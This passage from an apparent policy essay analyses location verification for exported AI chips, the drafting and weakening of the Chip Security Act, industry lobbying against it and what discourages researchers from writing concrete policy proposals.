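Inspecting every site every year would raise the total to about $25 million. The number of sites is the assumption that most needs checking, and the bureau could estimate it from its own licence records.

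**Measure of success.** A better measure than the number of reports is the share of exported chips whose location a ping or an inspector has confirmed in the past 90 days. The outcome that matters is how many chips smugglers still get into China, but there is no good baseline for it. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security put the number for 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. With a range that wide, smuggling could halve without anyone being able to prove it. The bureau should therefore begin random inspections before the new duties apply. It could also track the price of banned chips in China, which should rise if smuggling gets harder.

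### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been working on a version of this idea since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025). The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) lists four Republican and four Democratic sponsors for a companion bill in the House. Cotton's bill would give Commerce 180 days to require that covered chips have a way to verify their location before they are exported. Licensed exporters would have to tell the bureau promptly if they learned that a chip was somewhere else, had a different user or had been the target of tampering.

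In July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text with its edits visible, loosened the bill by changing 180 days to one year. It also changed "outfitted with" to "be secured by", which seems to allow checks that are not built into the chip.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version of the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the computer maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the case gave the bill new urgency.

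In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) compared the March version of the bill with the original. Commerce can now choose among several mechanisms, including pings and "periodic" audits, and an audit on a predictable date gives a smuggler time to prepare. The study of better mechanisms is due after two years instead of one. Commerce then has up to two more years to require them, and the original "shall" has become "may". Improved checks could therefore arrive four years after the law, or never. Rehman has no legal experience and found these problems just by reading the bill, which suggests that a first check of how a bill would work in practice can take little effort or legal expertise.

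Rehman assumed that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, had lengthened the deadlines. The association's public objection can't have caused the change, because it came in March 2026, eight months after the one-year deadline appeared in the House draft. Companies may have asked for the change privately, though. Officials also influence bills. When the same committee rewrote a related bill in January, its chairman said the new version drew on "technical assistance" from the Trump administration, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

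The table compares the worked example with the Act. The entries on chips, penalties, money and success describe Cotton's original text.

| | Worked example | Chip Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Bureau of Industry and Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Chips | Exports in the controlled classes | Exports in the same classes and their successors |
| Reports | Every quarter, from exporters and operators | When something goes wrong. Commerce may ask for more |
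| Verification | Pings and random inspections | Commerce chooses the mechanism |
| Register of chips | Compulsory | Optional |
| Penalties | Existing fines and a stop on shipments | None of its own |
| Staff and money | 13 people, $7.25 million a year | None specified |
| Measure of success | Share of chips confirmed, estimated smuggling | Studies of the mechanisms, but no target for smuggling |

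The Act does not cover chips inside the United States, so it would not show the government where most chips are. It also does not specify how precisely a check must locate a chip. Legislators often leave such details to an agency because officials can update a rule more easily than Congress can amend a law. But Commerce would then have to settle them under a deadline, possibly with no new staff, while companies lobby it. A researcher who had already worked out an inspection plan and its cost could submit them during the consultation.

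### Whether the technology exists

The original bill called for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". That wording stops Commerce from requiring techniques that don't exist yet, but it also lets companies argue that nothing is feasible yet. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

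Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the House bill, heard something different in private. He said Nvidia's representatives told him during technical discussions that the company could of course track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account became more believable on 30 November, when Nvidia announced that it would require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track processors for American government audits. A legislator without Foster's technical knowledge might have accepted the association's letter as conclusive.

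The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks could make the chips, and the systems that depend on them, less secure. This concern is reasonable for anything that adds code to a chip, but it hardly applies to an inspector who reads serial numbers. Cotton's bill ordered a study of new vulnerabilities only for the later, more advanced mechanisms. Independent engineers could have tested the basic ones for vulnerabilities while the bill was in committee.

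### A draft that was ready

In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House backing, to remove the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks, the act's author, said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. The politics had changed by 3 December 2026, when senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and he acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. The hearing followed revelations about Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer that prosecutors are investigating over smuggling. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and Huang has denied sharing sensitive information.

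The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee cleared the Chip Security Act and two other export bills for inclusion in the defence bill that same day. House Republicans released the combined text of more than 4,000 pages on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. Congress had not passed the bill by 9 December but was on track to do so within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

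This is close to what Kingdon's framework would predict. Nobody could have planned for the scandal, but the bills had been negotiated for months and were ready when it came. In September's talks on an AI safety bill, by contrast, negotiators had no agreed text to work from. Chip exports are also an easier subject, since both parties want to limit China's access to chips, so having a draft ready explains only part of the difference.

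Public opinion was also favourable, though less so than Banks suggested. He said over 60 percent of Americans opposed sending the best chips to China. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that in the survey he was citing, 57 percent supported strict limits on such sales and 36 percent opposed them. His figure came from a broader question, on which 64 percent said trade policy should put military advantage ahead of sales. Anyone assessing support for a bill should ask people about what that bill would do.

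### What discourages researchers from doing this work

Specific proposals become outdated quickly. The two chips Green-Lowe named in 2025 were already behind Nvidia's newest generation, while the vague version of his sentence will still make sense in ten years. Specific proposals also attract opponents. A trade association opposed a requirement for every exported chip, whereas a general call to "monitor compute" threatens nobody's sales. Such opposition is somewhat useful to researchers because it raises technical objections while there is still time to test them.

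Researchers at American charities often worry about the limits on lobbying. These limits are real but leave room for most of the work. A charity that chooses the tax authority's spending test may use 20 percent of its first $500,000 of yearly spending for lobbying, then 15, 10 and 5 percent of further slices, up to $1 million in total. One that spends $2 million a year could therefore use:

$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $25,000 = $250,000

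Sending a legislator a draft bill and asking her to introduce it generally counts towards a charity's lobbying limit. Comments to an agency on a proposed regulation don't, and neither does technical advice that a congressional committee has requested in writing. A study can also reach a firm conclusion without counting, if it presents the facts fully and fairly. Green-Lowe complained that researchers use the law as an excuse to hedge conclusions it lets them state plainly. Charities may not support or oppose candidates at all.

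Building a career on this work is a harder problem, because journals are unlikely to publish a budget for ten inspectors and a private memo earns its author no citations. Government jobs offer a more direct route into implementation, which 80,000 Hours thinks is often a bigger bottleneck than ideas. But it warns that most federal jobs require American citizenship, many involve long hours and little security, and working for one party can close off jobs with the other. People who move between research and government may therefore lose standing in both.

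Some funders and institutes have supported this kind of work. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, listed policy development, law and technical AI governance among the subjects of a call for proposals. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published "The Launch Sequence", a collection of concrete AI projects, in 2025. In 2024, a year before Cotton introduced his bill, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy studied using signal delay to check the location of chips. Published figures for how much any funder spends on drafting, costing or rehearsing rules are hard to find, so outsiders can't tell whether this work's share of policy research spending is growing.
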